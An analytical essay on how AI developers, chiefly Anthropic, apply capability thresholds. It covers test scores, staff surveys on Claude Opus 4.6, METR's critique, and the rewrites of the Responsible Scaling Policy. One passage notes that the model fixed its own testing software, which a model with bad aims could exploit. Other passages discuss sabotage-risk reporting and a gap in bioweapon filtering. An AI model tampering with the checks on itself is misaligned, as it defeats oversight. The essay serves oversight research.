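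The forty trainers should have permanent jobs. In quiet years they can run the panel's trials and practise on current models, which will keep their skills up to date. If the government lets them go whenever AI seems to be slowing down, it will have to find forty new ones before it can train anybody else.

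## What happened when AI developers relied on triggers

The inspectors' trigger is invented, but AI developers have been applying real ones since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels, if a model passed certain capability thresholds. In 2024, it added a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic relied first on tests and then on the opinions of its staff to decide whether a model had crossed this threshold, and later rewrote it.

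Until February 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to protect the model against theft and write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

### When models passed the tests

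Anthropic began with automated tests meant to show that a model had not reached the threshold. One set consisted of small research projects modelled on the work of its staff. Anthropic was confident that a model scoring below 0.6 could not replace a junior researcher. A model that scored higher needed a closer look, but the score didn't show that it could replace one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514 in autumn 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 soon afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 in February 2026.

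In another test, a model had to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6 reports that the model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the usual software around it and a 427-fold speed-up with experimental software. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests in this group, and Anthropic decided to stop using them.

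Tests like these are informative only while models fail them, so they stopped being useful just as the decision became difficult. Anthropic considered building longer tasks, but for Opus 4.6 it relied mainly on a survey of its own staff.

### Three surveys of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic had also surveyed staff about the two earlier models. It recruited most of the Opus 4.5 group from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. For Opus 4.6, it included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate.

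| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 7 | 18 | 16 |
| Question | Can the model completely automate a junior researcher? | The same | Is it more than 50% likely that better software could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months? |
| Said yes | 0 | 0, though two called it a near-complete replacement | 5 at first |
| Rule for ruling the threshold out | Under half say yes, and the median productivity boost is below threefold | The same | None set in advance |
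| Median productivity gain | About 25% | 100% | 100% |

Of the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6, 11 thought a replacement was unlikely, three thought it was likely with improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model was unlikely to manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 thought the model had crossed the threshold.

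The first answers would have satisfied the old rule, since five out of 16 is 31% and a gain of 100% is a twofold boost. But Anthropic had set no rule this time. It expected a model past the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its research areas, and it used the survey to inform the executive responsible for the policy. Outsiders therefore couldn't know in advance how many affirmative answers would have changed the decision.

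It was reasonable to follow up with people whose answers were inconsistent, but Anthropic doesn't report following up with the 11 who said "unlikely", some of whom may also have misread the question. Following up with only one side can move the result in only one direction. The IDEA protocol avoids this by having everyone answer a second time.

The comments were more informative than the count. Staff said that Opus 4.6 sometimes took less than a day, with some help, to finish a task that would take an entry-level researcher a week. They also said it struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new and to keep track of large codebases. If these comments were turned into sub-problems to rate, the next survey could show which weaknesses had gone.

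### What METR accepted and what it didn't

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) used the same survey and rated the risk from automated research as "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed with the rating, but did not think Anthropic's evidence established it. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

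The second kind of evidence, what the public does with a model, exists only after release, so it can't help a company that has to decide before then whether the model has crossed a threshold.

The most serious fault in the survey was its lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it, and the survey would have looked unanimous. A 40% chance is far too high to support a rating of "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

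METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Staff who have spent little time with a new model are even less able to guess what it could do with better software.

The survey's wording may have encouraged low ratings as well. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was a main input in ruling the next safety level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about entry-level researcher capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample minor problems.

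Two other objections concerned the argument as a whole. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI would automate AI research before those fields. It also reasoned that a model that couldn't fully automate AI research posed little risk of this kind. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

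METR also found a factual error. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question a second time. Anthropic thought this person had "clearly" been answering something different, and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR prepared a second version of its review without this objection, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

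METR asked for better questions, a larger sample, neutral wording, and details of how long each person had used the model. It also suggested tracking measures that might change earlier, such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on AI research.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, but it did not do so or remove anything. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. This review is easier to trust because it is so critical, but a mild review under the same terms would be hard to interpret.

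### When a minority is right

A critic of the Opus 4.5 assessment objected to the majority rule. The critic argued that if a quarter of the staff thought a model could replace a junior researcher, that would be strong evidence that it might, but under Anthropic's rule their opinion would not affect the result. The critic agreed that Opus 4.5 was probably below the threshold, but mostly because of evidence from outside the system card.

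Suppose only 30% of staff have used a capable model well enough to notice that it can do the work, and 5% would say yes about a model that can't. If 16 people answer independently, a rule that needs eight of them to say yes will miss the capable model 93% of the time. A rule that needs four will miss it 25% of the time and give a false alarm less than 1% of the time. Half is clearly a poor threshold, though a real survey would do worse than these figures because people who work together don't answer independently.

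The best objection to a lower threshold is that a minority may have misunderstood the question, which Anthropic says explains at least some of the five answers about Opus 4.6. The remedy is to word the question better and ask everyone again, and a lower threshold would still be right for the second round.

The testing, like the survey, had a problem with independence. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic thought the risk was small for this model, but acknowledged that a model with bad aims could exploit such an arrangement.

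Staff also had an interest in the answer, though perhaps a weaker one than it seems. Opus 4.6 already had the security that the threshold required, and Anthropic had promised to publish a report on the model's sabotage risk whatever the survey found. That report covered much of the same material as the affirmative case. A yes would therefore have changed little for the company directly, although announcing it would have been awkward. There is no sign that anyone answered dishonestly.

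In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead based on a staff survey, though he thought other companies' systems were worse. The wording of the answers seems to have been the survey's most damaging fault, and it would also have been the easiest to fix. Asking a hundred people would not have helped much when the lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50%.

Anthropic published the sabotage report anyway, so it did not have to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. This works when a safeguard takes little time or money. It would not work for a safeguard that delays a release by a year, because then the company has to know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

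### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

On 24 February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve.

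In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

The old policy had worked in some respects. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic brought the third safety level, which includes those filters, into force in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version.

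Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A public roadmap sets nonbinding goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers its models and safeguards together and rates the overall risk in each area.

Critics said Anthropic had abandoned a commitment. Under the earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. The new policy recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

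In its defence, Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also says it could have kept the old structure by making the higher safety levels easy to meet, which would have defeated their purpose.

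The critics are right that Anthropic's promise to hold back a model was unconditional and now depends on what competitors do. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so it could have raised that argument when it made the promise. The defence is stronger on safeguards, because RAND judged that nobody could yet protect against the most capable state attackers. Whether the change makes the world safer depends mainly on how other companies would respond to a pause, which nobody has tested.

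Part of the if-then structure survives in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which commits the company to delay a model that has passed the automation threshold, if necessary, in either of two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

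Both conditions require Anthropic to know about other companies' unreleased models and safeguards, and it admits that it often won't. The conditions will probably also be hard to meet when several companies are close together, which makes a miss more likely. Anthropic later added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

A risk report suits ambiguous evidence better than a yes-or-no answer, because the developer can explain what it is unsure of. But a change of rating need not lead to any particular action. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be stronger than its best public one, but it was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic's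 policy does not require new safeguards for this increase in the rating.

### A threshold reworded three times

The threshold for automated research changed as well.

| Version | Main condition |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but "progress" means the capabilities of AI, not the productivity of researchers |
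| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress |

Version 2.1 also had a higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI development, and the later wordings are closer to it. Version 3.4 also treats the threshold as crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It has no threshold at the level of a single junior researcher, although Anthropic says adding earlier thresholds may be sensible.

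Anthropic (2026) made the April change because readers had found two meanings in the wording of version 3.0. The meanings differ greatly, because doubling what each researcher gets done doesn't double progress, which also depends on computing power. As an example of doubled progress, Anthropic supposes that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, or ninefold together. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' growth, or 81-fold.

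The July change dealt with a harder case, in which new ideas are getting harder to find and progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI restores the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the steady trend gives no reason to expect acceleration. Version 3.4 instead compares the present pace with both the expected pace and the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

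That is a sensible way to detect a runaway acceleration, which is what Anthropic wants the threshold to capture. But if the threshold is also meant to show when AI does most of the research, it can miss this, because progress could continue at its usual speed while people lose track of how their own models are built.

The changes also make it hard to follow one threshold over time. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic described a "gray zone" around the junior-researcher threshold and expected models to cross it soon. In the risk report published later that month, it described the same model as "far from" automating the activities needed for research in key fields. Both statements may be true, because the second refers to a much higher bar, but a reader who saw only the conclusions might think that the danger had receded. If Anthropic had rated Opus 4.6 under both wordings, as a panel should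 when it changes a level, readers would not have had to guess whether its assessment of the model had changed or only the threshold.

According to a report on Webull, Anthropic concluded in August that its models did not meet the current threshold. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products, and AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its speed. Anthropic had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were again becoming too easy. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low".

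METR's estimate for October is about twice the historical pace, probably mostly because of AI, which is almost exactly the new threshold. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the policy requires a doubling of the fastest sustained pace, not of the average, and a reason to expect further acceleration. The estimate is also so uncertain that two careful people could apply the same wording and disagree.

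Anthropic has avoided a full assessment of some recent models by comparing them with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, explains that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This saves work and is safe as long as the comparison covers the abilities that matter. A model could be no better overall and still be much better at choosing experiments, so the comparison should cover each sub-problem.

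### Who decides that a threshold is met?

At Anthropic, internal teams write an assessment and another team criticises it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then decide. Readers argued about a similar arrangement in the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which discusses the 2024 version. One objected that a chief executive has an enormous incentive to deploy. Another replied that the executives would only approve or reject a written case that the model was below the threshold. That limits what they can claim, but they still judge whether the case is good enough.

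OpenAI's arrangement was similar under the framework it published in April 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, but the company's leadership made the final decision and could act without the group. A board committee oversaw the process. At both companies, the people who judged whether the condition was met were also responsible for the company's commercial success. The inspectors' trigger avoids this conflict because the panel's chair makes the ruling.

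Anthropic has one further check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside the company's management. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should at least request one next time.

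Otherwise, outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automation threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, this rule doesn't require the outside review that could correct the mistake. A better rule would require review when a model comes near the threshold, or when the company's own experts disagree about whether the model is past it.

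### Honouring triggers from years ago

A proposal called the retroactive if-then commitment would make it harder for developers to loosen a threshold as models approach it. A developer asks what trigger a careful person would have written several years ago, before today's models seemed ordinary, and then acts as if it had committed to that trigger at the time.

The argument for triggers is that people get used to gradual change. Someone in 2020 might well have written that once AI produced most of the code at a leading AI company, the company should stop until outsiders had checked its safety. Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic, but reaching that milestone did not in itself require anyone to act. Anthropic recognised this danger in one of its biology tests, warning that comparing each model with the last could hide that an important threshold had been crossed. Comparing Opus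 5 with Fable 5 carries some of the same risk.

Almost nobody wrote such triggers in 2020, so people can now imagine whichever one suits their opinion. Old triggers can also be wrong. One written in 1990, for example, might have fired when a computer beat the world chess champion. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without help. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had first considered didn't justify those safeguards, and made the threshold a point for running more tests. It explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

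A weaker version of the proposal avoids most of these problems. Developers could count only triggers published at the time. When a model meets one, the developer would have to carry out the original action or explain publicly what it has learned since that makes the action unnecessary. Anthropic's explanation in 2024 might well have met this requirement. The government could do the same by keeping the first signed version of the inspectors' trigger and recording in every round whether that version would have fired.

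### How the failures show early

Most of what went wrong at Anthropic was visible, at least in part, before it mattered.

| Failure | Early sign |
|---|---|
| Tests no longer rule anything out | A model narrowly passes one, as Opus 4.5 did by 0.004 |
| A survey can't support the conclusion | Nobody has said beforehand which answers would change the decision |
| Dissent disappears from the result | The first answers differ from the published ones |
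| A threshold moves away from the models | The company expects to cross it soon, and publishes no rating under the old wording |
| Nobody outside checks the decision | The company decides when a check is compulsory |

Small breaches can also be a warning. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because short deadlines had led to rushed work. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. But six months is a long time between tests when time horizons double in less than four, and planners should notice when a developer responds to a missed deadline by allowing itself more time.

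Another sign is that a developer changes a safeguard or a pass mark when a model is close to it. In May 2025, the month its third safety level came into force, Anthropic narrowed the level's security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that so few employees could do this that the risk hardly changed. It also moved the pass mark for a trial in which experts use a model to plan the construction of a virus. It had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning, and later lowered the figure to 1.8 on expert advice. The groups using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 averaged 5.6 and 6.6 errors. Both results were above either figure, but the change made the margin comfortable instead of narrow. Each change may have been correct, but an outsider should have approved them before the results were known.

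A trigger can also fire on time without the safeguard fully taking effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Anthropic began using filters that block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but did not run them on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The policy allowed lighter safeguards for sufficiently trusted users, but 50,000 people is a very large group to trust. Someone with a list of every way to reach the model could have found the gap in the first week by sending a harmless test request through each one.
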